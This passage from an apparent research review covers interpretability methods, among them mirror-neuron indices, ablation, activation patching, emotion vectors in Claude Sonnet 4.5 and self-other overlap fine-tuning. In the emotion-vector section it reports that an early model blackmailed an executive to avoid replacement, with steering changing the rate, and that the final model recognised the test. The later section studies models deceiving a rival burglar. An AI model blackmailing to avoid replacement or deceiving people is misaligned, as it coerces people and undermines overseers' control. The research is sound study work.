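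The choice of random weights matters, because Heap and colleagues found that random weights with the same mean and variance as Pythia's trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than Pythia's actual starting weights did. The division in step 3 removes most of the original CMNI's sensitivity to the size of the weights. Taking the standard deviation over all conditions together is safer than taking it over calm states alone, because a unit that is almost never active in calm states would otherwise get a very large score.

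Claims about particular units, such as L1N7, need a further correction. The detailed network has 34 hidden units, so testing each at the 5% level would produce 1.7 false positives on average. The simplest correction divides 5% by 34, which requires a p of about 0.0015 or less. No unit could pass with 100 random networks, because the lowest possible p is 0.0099. At least 679 random networks would be needed. Another option is to compare L1N7's score with the highest unit score in each random network, which accounts for L1N7 being one of the best of 34 units.

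The choice of network can also bias the results, because Wyrick saved more than 3,500 checkpoints and some will have a high index by luck. One could avoid this by fixing the settings and the number of epochs in advance, training 20 new networks, and reporting the results for all of them.

Besides random weights, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests shuffled labels and partly trained networks as comparisons, and each comparison tests something different. For example, networks trained on Frog and Toad states with the correct moves shuffled would show how much of the index comes from training of any kind and how much from learning this game.

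If the trained network beat all these comparisons, we would know that learning the game had strengthened the response to both players. We still wouldn't know what the response represents, since training could also strengthen a unit that detects large numbers. A result no better than random wouldn't show that the units are useless, since later layers can learn to use a response that existed before training.

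### One neuron or many

The CMNI scores units one at a time, whereas a probe uses a weighted sum of units, called a direction in activation space. Brain cells often respond to several variables at once. Bernardi and colleagues rarely found cells that responded to a single variable, and in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in people playing a chasing game responded to a mixture of the player's own position, the prey's and the predator's. Unlike the CMNI, a transfer test works equally well whether a variable has its own unit or is spread over many.

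For several years, many researchers thought that artificial neurons were the wrong thing to study. Anthropic (2023) found the neuron "not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping directions. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to try to separate these concepts.

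Cammarata helped produce some of the original evidence for this view but rejected it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay is based partly on a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures turned out to have grown from a single job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job.

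In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion by looking at both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to a language model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a model's workings takes no more neurons than autoencoder features.

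A single neuron may still not be enough. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that single neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons one model needs. For each word, they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of a layer that the model had selected, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose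 about twentyfold.

These results make it reasonable to look at single units, but a unit with one clear function may not have the function we hoped to find. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that promotes the word "John" in unrelated texts about the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the last of the four Gospels. The neuron consistently promotes the same next word, but it doesn't represent a particular person. Similarly, a unit that responds to both Frog's distress and Toad's could have the single function of making a hop less likely.

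Cammarata trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had coarser units, such as one for cars in general instead of several for different kinds. A layer of 17 units is therefore likely to have a unit for "something is wrong" but not one for distress in particular.

Scoring directions instead of units would avoid missing a code spread across many units, but it makes a response to both players' distress almost useless as evidence. If the Frog and Toad patterns are scaled to the same length and added, the sum can be used as weights for a total that rises with either player's distress, unless the two patterns are exact opposites. Nearly every network, trained or not, will therefore have a "mirror direction". To count as evidence, a direction has to be fixed using one player's states and then tested on the other's.

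## Ablation and patching in artificial networks

A probe can find distress information that the network never uses. To learn whether a unit affects the network's moves, a researcher has to change the unit's activation and see whether the moves change. Wyrick inferred the three circuits in the Frog and Toad network from weights and average activations, without changing any unit's activation.

### Three ways to remove a unit

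An ablation experiment has three steps:

1. Run the network on a set of game states and record its moves.
2. Run it on the same states again, but replace one unit's activation with a substitute value.
3. Let the later layers continue from there, and compare the moves.

Zero ablation replaces a unit's activation with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the unit's average activation over some set of states, and resample ablation replaces it with the unit's activation from another state, chosen at random.

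Zero can be a misleading ablation value because some units are never normally silent. L1N0, for example, has an average activation of about 0.042 in calm states. Most first-layer units have negative weights, averaging −0.0469, into L2N0, the second-layer unit that collects input from the four candidate mirror neurons. At that weight, L1N0 lowers L2N0's sum by 0.042 × 0.0469 ≈ 0.002 in calm states. Setting L1N0 to zero would therefore raise the sum by 0.002, the same amount that Toad's distress adds to L2N0's average activation. The network might then react as if Toad were in trouble, even though L1N0 hardly responds to distress.

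Mean ablation, which holds a neuron at its average activation, would avoid this for L1N0 but could set L1N3 too high in calm states. If the four distress conditions are equally common, L1N3's overall average is 0.048, the same as its average when Frog is in distress. Its average over calm states alone, 0.005, would be a better substitute.

Resample ablation uses only values that the unit really produces, but the results are noisy. When McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated parts of a language model in *The Hydra Effect*, they took substitute values from 15 other prompts. The averages were reliable, but the effects of individual substitutes varied widely.

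### What removal should change

In the game, a stuck Frog should jump for a fly, and a stuck Toad may need help. If a unit carries a shared distress variable, removing it should make the network worse at both responses, but not at responding to other striking events. If the unit tracks generic salience, removing it should impair responses to all striking events. If the unit only discourages hopping, removing it should make the network worse at every move other than hopping, including an ordinary leap over rough ground.

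The striking event used for comparison must require its own move. A harmless sneeze would not work because it never changes the correct move, which leaves no response for ablation to remove. A rare swarm of flies would work if it made jumping the best move and had as large an input value as distress.

The researcher should measure accuracy separately for each response, since overall accuracy can hide a large loss. States that call for help make up 10% of the test set, and the detailed network gets about 96% of them right. If ablation halved that accuracy and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would fall only from 92.1% to 87.3%. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found this pattern in image classifiers, where removing a single unit often greatly reduced accuracy on a few classes while hardly changing overall accuracy.

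Removing any active unit may disturb a network, so the candidates should be compared with randomly chosen units that match them in average activation and in how much they vary. Such matches are hard to find in a layer of only 17 units. Eight of the other 13 have nearly the same averages as L1N0 and barely respond to distress, so setting them to zero is a different kind of disturbance from zeroing a candidate. One solution is to shift each comparison unit's activation by as much as ablation shifts the candidate's.

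### Patching from one run to another

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two prompts about landmarks. The experimenter runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in that component. If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably helps the model recall where landmarks are.

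The most informative patch for a candidate mirror neuron copies its activation from a state where Frog is stuck into a calm state where Frog should hop, and into a state where Toad is stuck and needs help.

If the distress unit is shared, patching it in the calm state should make the network behave as if someone were stuck. Its move might then depend on the rest of the state, such as whether a fly is overhead. When Toad is stuck, the patch should change little, because it replaces one distress value with another. If Frog jumps instead of helping, the activation carries something specific to Frog's trouble, so the code is not fully shared.

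In both patches, a unit that tracks salience would give the same results as a shared distress unit. Telling them apart requires activations from other events. In the table, the calm state is one in which Frog should hop, and the ordinary leap is one over common rough ground.

| Activation copied from | Into | Shared distress | Generic salience | Any move except a hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog stuck | Calm state | Hops less | Hops less | Hops less |
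| Frog stuck | Toad stuck | Still helps | Still helps | Still helps |
| Calm state | Toad stuck | Helps less | Helps less | Helps less |
| Swarm of flies | Toad stuck | Helps less | Still helps | Still helps |
| Ordinary leap | Toad stuck | Helps less | Helps less | Still helps |

Patching in the unit's activation from the swarm of flies tests whether the unit codes distress or salience. If it codes salience, the swarm activates it about as much as Toad's distress does, so Frog still helps. If it codes distress, the swarm leaves it near its calm level, and the patch removes the signal that Toad is in trouble.

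### How much L2N0 could matter

Wyrick used the term "self-preservation circuit" for the path that runs from the four candidates through L2N0 to the leap. Wyrick did not calculate the circuit's effect, but the published figures allow a rough estimate.

When both players are in distress, L2N0's average activation is 0.0102. Its weight to the leap is 9.62, so it adds 0.0102 × 9.62 ≈ 0.1 to the leap's score. The output layer converts score differences into odds, so if the leap gains d points relative to another move, its odds over that move are multiplied by e^d (e ≈ 2.718).

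L2N0 also lowers the scores of the other three moves, with an average weight of −3.84. Its average activation rises by 0.0095, from 0.0007 in calm states to 0.0102 when both players are in distress. The leap therefore gains

0.0095 × (9.62 + 3.84) ≈ 0.128

points on the average of the other moves, and its odds multiply by e^0.128 ≈ 1.14. If a leap had a 10% chance before, it would now have about 11%. With only one player in distress, the factor is about 1.04 for Frog and 1.03 for Toad.

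This is a small effect for a unit that the dissertation presents as the main hub for distress signals, but an average can hide larger effects in particular states. L2N0 might be inactive in four-fifths of the double-distress states and reach 0.051 in the rest, which would give the same average. There, it would double the odds of a leap, which could change the move if a leap was already a close second, but not if the network was nearly certain to jump.

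The effect is unlikely to be much larger than that. Even if all four candidates were three standard deviations above their double-distress averages, they would add only about 0.045 to L2N0's sum. (The sum also includes a constant, which the dissertation does not give.)

L2N0 is in the last hidden layer, so zero ablation subtracts its contribution to the four scores. Its activation in each state is enough to calculate the result exactly. Ablation is more important for a first-layer unit such as L1N3, which acts through 17 second-layer units. Removing L1N3 may push some of their sums above or below zero, and the effects may add up or cancel.

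The candidates should also be ablated and patched as a group. Copying L1N3's average for Frog's distress into a calm state would raise L2N0's sum by only about 0.0015. L1N12 and L1N13 have similar averages in all four conditions, so removing one might have little effect while the other remains.

### Disrupting units in cooperating agents

Jiang, Gu and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran ablations of this kind in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (2026; first published online in September 2025). They trained pairs of mice to poke their noses into separate ports within 0.75 seconds of each other to get water, then trained pairs of artificial agents on a similar game.

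Each agent moves around its own half of an eight-by-eight grid. Both must reach their "nose-poke" squares within two steps of each other and then go to a water square. A completed round earns 4 points, a poke without the partner loses half a point, and every other step loses a tenth of a point. The squares move after every success, so memorising a route doesn't work. Each agent's network has 256 ReLU units that also receive their own previous activations. Unlike the Frog and Toad networks, it learns from rewards.

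Jiang and colleagues identified two groups of units. "Hold" units are most active when the agent is near its square and its partner is far away, so the agent should wait. "Proceed" units are most active when both agents are near their squares. The researchers ranked the units in each group by how closely their activations followed these distances, then zeroed up to 40 of them.

Removing proceed units cut the number of pokes by 73%. The agents completed fewer rounds, but did not make more mistimed pokes. Removing hold units hardly changed the number of pokes, but more of them were mistimed, as we would expect if the agents had become worse at waiting. Removing random units had little effect, whether the researchers matched them to the hold or proceed units by number or by variance.

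Matching the variance rules out the objection that the random units were less active. However, the researchers chose them from units without a significant link to holding or proceeding, so these units may also have mattered less to the game in other ways. The difference between the hold and proceed units is stronger evidence, because the researchers selected both groups by similar methods and removing each group caused different mistakes.

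Proceed units respond to the approach of both self and partner, so a co-activation index might well count them as mirror neurons. But a unit that only triggers poking could be active when both agents are close, and removing it would also reduce pokes. A useful test would be to remove the proceed units while the agent can earn a reward by poking alone, as it could in the first stage of training. If the agent still stopped poking, the units would probably be driving the poke itself.

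In the mice, silencing the anterior cingulate cortex also reduced cooperation, just as silencing it in rats reduced freezing at another rat's pain. But the silencing affected many kinds of cells, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the role of particular representations in mice remains untested. UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* says the findings confirm that "specialized neural circuits" drive cooperation in both mice and AI, but the study disrupted specialised units only in the AI agents.

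### When removing a unit changes little

A unit can respond very selectively and still be unimportant. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues ablated units in picture-classifying networks and reported that a unit's class selectivity, which is how much more strongly it responds to one class of picture than to the others, was a poor guide to how much damage its ablation caused. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that most units had little effect on accuracy when ablated individually, and that the important units were as likely to have ambiguous responses as clear ones.

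Later work complicated this result by finding that removing units hurt performance on particular classes, and that removing many units together had a different effect from removing them one at a time. The researchers suggested that selectivity is somewhat useful. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) explains that ablating single units can mislead because several units may carry the same information.

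Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to develop such units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by penalising class selectivity during training. Their networks did not need selective units to perform well, and in some cases did better without them.

The same method could test the claim that mirror patterns support cooperation. A researcher could train Frog and Toad networks with a penalty on mirror scores and see whether they still learn when to help. The penalty would have to use the scale-corrected score, because otherwise training could reduce it just by rescaling the units. If the networks helped just as accurately, mirror neurons would be unnecessary for helping in this game.

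### When other parts compensate

Removing an important component may change little if another compensates for it. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a language model with 7 billion weights, using prompts that required factual knowledge. In their examples, when they ablated an attention layer, which moves information between words, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect.

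Suppose one layer adds 3 points to the score of the right answer and a later layer adds 1. If removing the first layer makes the later one add 3, the total falls only from 4 to 3. Ablation then makes the first layer appear to be worth 1 point, although it was contributing 3. McGrath and colleagues also found a second kind of compensation, in which some later layers that normally reduce the score of the most likely answer reduced it less after the ablation.

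One possible cause of such backups is dropout, which favors networks with spare units, but the language model was trained without it. The detailed Frog and Toad network probably used dropout, since the checkpoint's name appears to give a rate of 12%. The network's second hidden layer can adjust to a missing first-layer unit, but there is no third hidden layer to compensate if L2N0 is missing.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers also counteract one another when nothing has been removed. They compared what successive layers add to a language model's running activations. In five of seven families of open models, each layer in much of the network tended to undo part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and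 0 means unrelated ones. This pattern was absent early in training and developed later.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer was reacting to the one before it by changing the size of the earlier layer's contribution before the next layer received it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes pushed in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the network. They caution that such extreme changes put the model in states it does not normally reach, and that this compensation may have a separate cause.

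The correction was selective: the next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and strengthened others. A unit in a language model could therefore respond to both self and other, but the next layer could erase its contribution. Measuring the unit's effect on both the next layer and the model's final answer would reveal this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats compensation as part of a wider problem called overdetermination, in which any one of several pathways is enough to produce a behaviour. Researchers can then find incompatible causal explanations for the same behaviour, and have done so even in random networks. A Frog and Toad network with random weights also chooses a move in every state, and removing its most mirror-like units might change some of those moves. Ablation results therefore need an untrained-network baseline, just as probe results do.

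### A patch that opens a new path

Patching can also make an unused part of a network look important. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that simply outputs the number it receives. Its three hidden units have these activations for an input x:

- The first is x, but its outgoing weight is 0, so it has no effect.
- The second is always 0, although its outgoing weight is 2.
- The third is x, and its outgoing weight is 1, so it alone produces the output.

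With an input of 1, the activations are 1, 0 and 1, and the output is 1. With an input of 5, they are 5, 0 and 5, and the output is 5.

Now patch from the run with 5 into the run with 1, but only along the direction that weights the first two units equally. Their total is 5 in one run and 1 in the other. The patch has to raise the total by 4, so it adds 2 to each unit. The activations become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is

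0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The first unit tracked the input but affected nothing, while the second could affect the output but never changed. Patching along their combined direction used the first unit's variation to switch on the second, which made it falsely appear that these two units carry the input to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. They searched one layer for a direction that carried the order of the names, and patching along it cut the model's preference for the right name by 47%. Yet patching the whole layer slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect later layers, patching cut the preference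 by only 13.5%.

For comparison, they found a direction in the model's running activations that did seem to encode the order. Patching it reversed the model's preference on average, even after they removed the disconnected part, which has no effect. Repeating a patch without this part is therefore a useful check.

A search for a "distress direction" in the Frog and Toad network would need this check. Its second hidden layer has 17 units but feeds only four scores, so the layer's activations can vary in at least 13 independent directions without changing any score. Some of those directions may track distress, and a search for effective patches could combine one of them with a direction that the network does not normally use.

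Patching a single unit can be misleading in a similar way. Two units might both rise when Toad is stuck, one making help more likely and the other making it less likely by the same amount. Together they would have no net effect on helping, but patching either one alone would change the move. Patching both together would show that they cancel out.

### What an effect on behaviour leaves open

A smoke alarm without its battery doesn't ring when there is smoke, but this doesn't mean the battery represents smoke. Similarly, a unit could be necessary for responding to both players' distress without representing that distress, for example by keeping the next layer's sums above zero. Testing responses to other events would expose such a unit, because removing it should impair many of those responses too.

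Patching is stronger evidence because it can show that different activations of the same unit lead to different moves. It doesn't show what those activations represent. Wyrick named L2N0's circuit after self-preservation because it promotes leaping, but a unit that detects rough ground should also promote leaping. Researchers who steer language models with emotion vectors face the same problem, since a change in behaviour doesn't establish that the vector represents the emotion it is named after.

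To interpret a unit, we need to know what changes its activation and how the network uses that activation. A unit that tracks whether the way forward is blocked could pass every patching test in the table, as it could the earlier control conditions. We could again use the harmless gate to identify such a unit, provided that Frog had to jump to open it. If removing the unit stopped Frog from opening the gate, the unit would not be specific to distress.

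## Emotion and self-other representations in large language models

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a conversation, self and other are both characters in the text, and the model usually writes the lines of a character called the Assistant. One research team has looked for representations of emotion in an existing model, and another has trained models to treat themselves and others more alike.

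### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they looked for a vector, or direction in activation space, in four steps:

1. They had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms.
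2. They ran the model on the stories and averaged its running activations over each story, starting at the 50th token.
3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average for all 171 emotions.
4. They found the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues and removed those patterns from every vector.

Step 3 removes one form of generic salience. A signal that rises equally for every emotional story is part of every emotion's average, so the subtraction cancels it. Step 4 removes patterns that also occur in unemotional text, although the main findings were similar without this step.

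Arousal remains after the subtraction because some emotions are more intense than others. The largest pattern of variation among the vectors accounted for 26% of the total and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second largest accounted for 15% and separated serene states from agitated or playful ones. Across 45 emotions that people had rated in earlier research, the first pattern correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

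The model therefore has roughly separate axes for how good an emotion is and how intense it is. The remaining 59% of the variation includes some noise and whatever distinguishes emotions that are alike in both respects, such as fear and anger. Arousal is only part of what the "afraid" vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this structure surprising, and suspect that a much simpler model of word meanings would show it too. Comparing Claude with such a baseline would show how much of the structure Claude adds.

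The researchers also tested whether the emotion vectors respond to meaning or only to particular words. In one prompt, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain. Changing only the dose, from safe to dangerous, changed the vectors' activation. They then compared 1,000 mg with 8,000 mg in a message from a user who feels great and wants more. Early layers showed no clear difference. In late layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, especially just before the Assistant's reply.

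This is a much better control than anything in the Frog and Toad study, because the topic, length and wording stay almost the same. Toad's 9 was a larger input than his 5, but a language model converts each token into its own learned list of numbers, so the 8 is not a larger input than the 1 in that sense. The model may still represent 8,000 as a larger quantity, so this prompt alone can't rule out a vector that just tracks large quantities. A prompt in which the larger number is good news, such as how many months' rent a family has saved, would test that. The prompt also doesn't separate fear from arousal, since an overdose is both frightening and urgent. Varying the size of a lottery win could separate them.

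To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs. In one test, the Assistant learns from company emails that another AI system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an early version of the model because the final version recognised the test too often. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, while adding "calm" lowered it to 0% and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%.

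The vectors' more specific content seems to matter, because neither arousal nor valence alone explains the results. Adding desperation and removing calm, which both increase arousal, increased blackmail, but so did steering away from "nervous", even though nervousness is an aroused state. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail despite their opposite valence.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

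The story vectors represent emotions without indicating who has them. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 passages in which one person felt one emotion and a second person felt another. When the text later mentioned one of the two people, that person's emotion became active in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low. The model can thus use the same set of vectors for different people at different moments.

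In a conversation, however, the model may need to represent both people's emotions at once. The researchers tested this as follows:

1. They had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, and assigned each speaker an emotion at random. An excited person might talk to a melancholy assistant.
2. They ran Claude on the dialogues and separated its activations on the person's lines from those on the assistant's lines.
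3. For each set of lines, they computed one group of vectors for the person's emotions and another for the assistant's.
4. They compared the four vectors for each emotion.

Random assignment matters because speakers' moods often match in real conversations. If frightened people usually talked to frightened assistants, a vector for one speaker's fear would also pick up the other's.

| | On the person's lines | On the assistant's lines |
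|---|---|---|
| Person's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker vectors for an emotion were very similar, and so were the two other-speaker vectors. But present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal. The researchers found no significant sign of vectors specific to the human or the assistant. The pattern was the same when they called the speakers Person 1 and Person 2.

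The two sets are nevertheless organised alike. Emotions whose vectors are close together in one set tend to be close in the other. Zhao and Schieber found something similar in monkeys' brain patterns for making and seeing movements.

The present-speaker vectors work like the word "I", which refers to whoever is talking. The code is shared between characters, since the model uses the same one for the user's fear in the user's lines and the Assistant's fear in the Assistant's lines. Whether this counts as shared self-other coding depends on the definition, because the model does not use a single variable for "someone in this conversation is afraid". While the Assistant answers a frightened user, the model represents the user's fear along a different direction from any fear it attributes to the Assistant. Claims about empathy concern this situation, where a probe trained on the Assistant's fear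 should do little better than chance at detecting the user's.

Near-orthogonal vectors could still share a modest arousal signal. If the two sets had only an arousal axis in common, and it accounted for 15% of the variation in each, their average cosine similarity would be roughly 0.15. Another comparison makes a shared signal unlikely. For each of the other speaker's emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues calculated the average arousal of the present-speaker emotions with similar vectors. If the sets shared an arousal signal, this average would rise with the arousal of the other speaker's emotion. Instead, the correlation was −0.47, so the other speaker's intense emotions tended to resemble calmer ones in the present speaker. For valence, the correlation was only 0.07. The researchers caution that biases in the model-written dialogues could have produced some of these relationships.

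Steering with the two sets of vectors also has different effects. When the Assistant replied to a simple greeting, the present-speaker "afraid" vector produced a frightened plea for help, while the other-speaker "afraid" vector produced reassurance. The other-speaker "angry" vector produced an apology. Some of the steered replies were barely coherent, so these examples are only suggestive. The present-speaker vector closest to other-speaker "angry" was "sorry" (cosine similarity 0.355). The closest to other-speaker "afraid" was "valiant" (0.268), while present-speaker "afraid" reached 0.205. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that this last similarity may reflect emotional contagion. If so, contagion is a small component, because only about 4% (0.205²) of the other-speaker vector's squared length lies along the present-speaker "afraid" vector.

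An other-speaker "afraid" vector might also represent the reply that fear calls for. Emotion vectors carry information about upcoming text. Their activations on the token just before the Assistant's reply correlated at 0.87 with those in the reply, compared with 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message. One could test this possibility by asking the Assistant to translate a frightened message into French, a task that calls for no reassurance. If the other-speaker vector tracks the user's fear, it should still be active.

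### Looking for a lasting emotional state

The emotion vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current or next phrase, but a person who has had bad news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked separately for a code that represents a character's emotion throughout a conversation. They trained one probe to distinguish 15 emotions in five kinds of dialogue.

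| What the character does | Probe accuracy (chance is 6.7%) |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

The test dialogues were not in the training data, but they came from the same collection of artificial dialogues. When the researchers ran the probe on a large set of natural documents, its activations were weak, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form that such a probe can't detect, or the model could retrieve the emotion from earlier text when needed.

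Another attempt shows that a probe's label can be misleading. The researchers derived vectors from dialogues in which a character felt one emotion but displayed another, hoping to find the hidden feeling. They then steered the model with the vector for hidden fear while it wrote the lines of a man whose life was in danger. Without steering, the man admitted that he was afraid, but with it he answered, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man." The vector carried information about fear, but it made the character deny being afraid.

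### Does anything mark an emotion as the model's own?

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions influence people, but they do not claim that the model feels anything. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, questions whether the vectors have even the functional role of feelings, partly because they lack what Williams calls "mineness". An actor, for example, can keep track of a character's sadness without being sad. The model uses the same vectors for the Assistant, the user and fictional characters, so they may represent emotions that it attributes to characters, including the Assistant.

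This objection changes what an overlap between self and other can show. When Carrillo and colleagues burned a rat's paw with a laser, they had good reason to think the rat was in pain before they looked at its brain cells. They could then test whether the same cells responded to another rat's pain. In a language model, the self and other conditions are both text about a character. A response to both may come from a general ability to interpret characters, with no first-person state in either case.

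Williams accepts that overlap doesn't rule out genuine functional feelings, because people probably use overlapping mechanisms for their own and others' emotions too. A later process that reads the emotion vectors might mark an emotion as one's own. Sofroniew and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods may have missed representations specific to the Assistant.

Another possible reply is that the vectors have a special role when the Assistant speaks, because they make the model act out the emotion. Williams answers that role-play would look the same, because an actor's beliefs about a character's feelings also shape the performance. The vectors active in the Assistant's ordinary replies were also active when a user asked it to play a sad character.

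Some philosophers argue instead that mental states in language models belong to the persona rather than to the underlying network. On that view, an emotion could be the Assistant's own even if the same network can produce other characters. Williams leans towards the role-play interpretation, partly because researchers can switch personas by changing a fairly small set of directions, whereas human personality doesn't seem to depend on a similar control.

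Williams proposes using these persona directions to steer a model towards a philosopher or an estate agent, then measuring its apparent pleasure in abstract debate. If the apparent pleasure rises for the philosopher and falls for the estate agent, that would be evidence for role-play rather than a stable state of the model itself. It wouldn't settle the matter for those who think the persona itself has the feelings.

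Williams also proposes a test that bears more directly on self and other. A team led by Han trained a model to move through a maze and found an activation axis that tracked how well the model was doing. The test would check whether this axis also tracks another player's success while the model only watches. The self condition would have a firmer basis than in a story, because training had rewarded or penalised the model's own moves.

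Behavioural evidence slightly strengthens the case for learned concepts. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), 72 people and eight language models rated imagined emotional situations for qualities such as pleasantness and effort. The models separated emotions more sharply than people did and showed less variety within each one. They also agreed with one another more than groups of people did. A standard concept of each emotion, learned from similar text, would explain these results well, but ratings alone can't distinguish uniform concepts from uniform feelings.

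### Training self and other to overlap

Carauleanu and colleagues called their training method self-other overlap fine-tuning and based it partly on research linking empathy and altruism in people to overlapping brain responses.

The training uses pairs of prompts. One tells the model that it intends to steal an object and asks which room it would recommend to itself. The other has the same wording, but with a burglar called Bob in place of "you" and "yourself". The program records the output of one attention layer for each prompt and adjusts the model to reduce the mean squared difference:

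loss = average of (self activation − other activation)².

The loss has no term for honesty. If two units have activations of 0.5 and 0.2 for the self prompt, and 0.3 and 0.6 for Bob's, the loss is (0.04 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.10.

In the main test, the prompt describes a scenario in which the model and Bob both want to steal a valuable object, but only the model knows where it is. Bob asks which room to look in. The researchers counted the answer as deceptive if the model recommended the room with a cheap object. They tested three open models, with 7, 27 and 78 billion weights, and trained each one five times.

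| Model | Deceptive answers | Self-other distance | General ability score | Knows where Bob thinks an object is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% → 17.3% | 0.107 → 0.078 | 7.26 → 7.30 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% → 9.4% | 0.527 → 0.527 | 8.81 → 8.40 | 100% → 100% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% → 2.7% | 0.593 → 0.315 | 8.96 → 8.50 | 100% → 95.2% |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. Carauleanu and colleagues report a different drop for Mistral in their workshop abstract, from 95.2% to 15.9%, so the starting rate seems to depend on the details of the test.

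The two larger models also became much more honest in new stories about a treasure hunt and an escape room, giving deceptive answers in at most 6.6% of cases. Mistral still deceived in 99.7% of treasure hunts and 59.2% of escape rooms. The last column of the table comes from a story in which the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places. The high scores show that the models could still tell Bob's view from their own, at least in this simple case.

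#### What a smaller distance can mean

The changes in distance don't match the changes in deception very well. Gemma's deceptive answers fell by about 91 percentage points while its self-other distance stayed the same. The distances in the table come from the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured Gemma's attention layers, where the distance fell from 11 to 7.67. But the training acts directly on an attention layer, so a smaller distance there is only weak evidence that the model as a whole represents self and other more alike.

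A smaller distance could also come from smaller activations. If every activation shrinks by 15%, every squared difference falls to 0.85² ≈ 0.72 of its former value. Mistral's distance fell to 0.73 of its former value, so shrinking every activation by about 15% would be enough to explain the drop. The CMNI is sensitive to scale for the same reason.

Training might blur many distinctions, including the one between self and other. This is worth checking. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues describe how fine-tuning on a few examples often changes a model's behaviour far outside those examples, which they call fine-tuning spillover. The two larger models also lost a modest amount of general ability, which suggests some wider change here too.

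Comparing other pairs of prompts would show how specific the effect is. The distances in this table are invented.

| Pair of prompts | Before training | After, if only self and other merge | After, if distinctions blur generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| You want to steal the vase / Bob wants to steal the vase | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Alice wants to steal the vase / Bob wants to steal the vase | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
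| Bob wants to steal the vase / Bob wants to return the vase | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A recipe / a tax form | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

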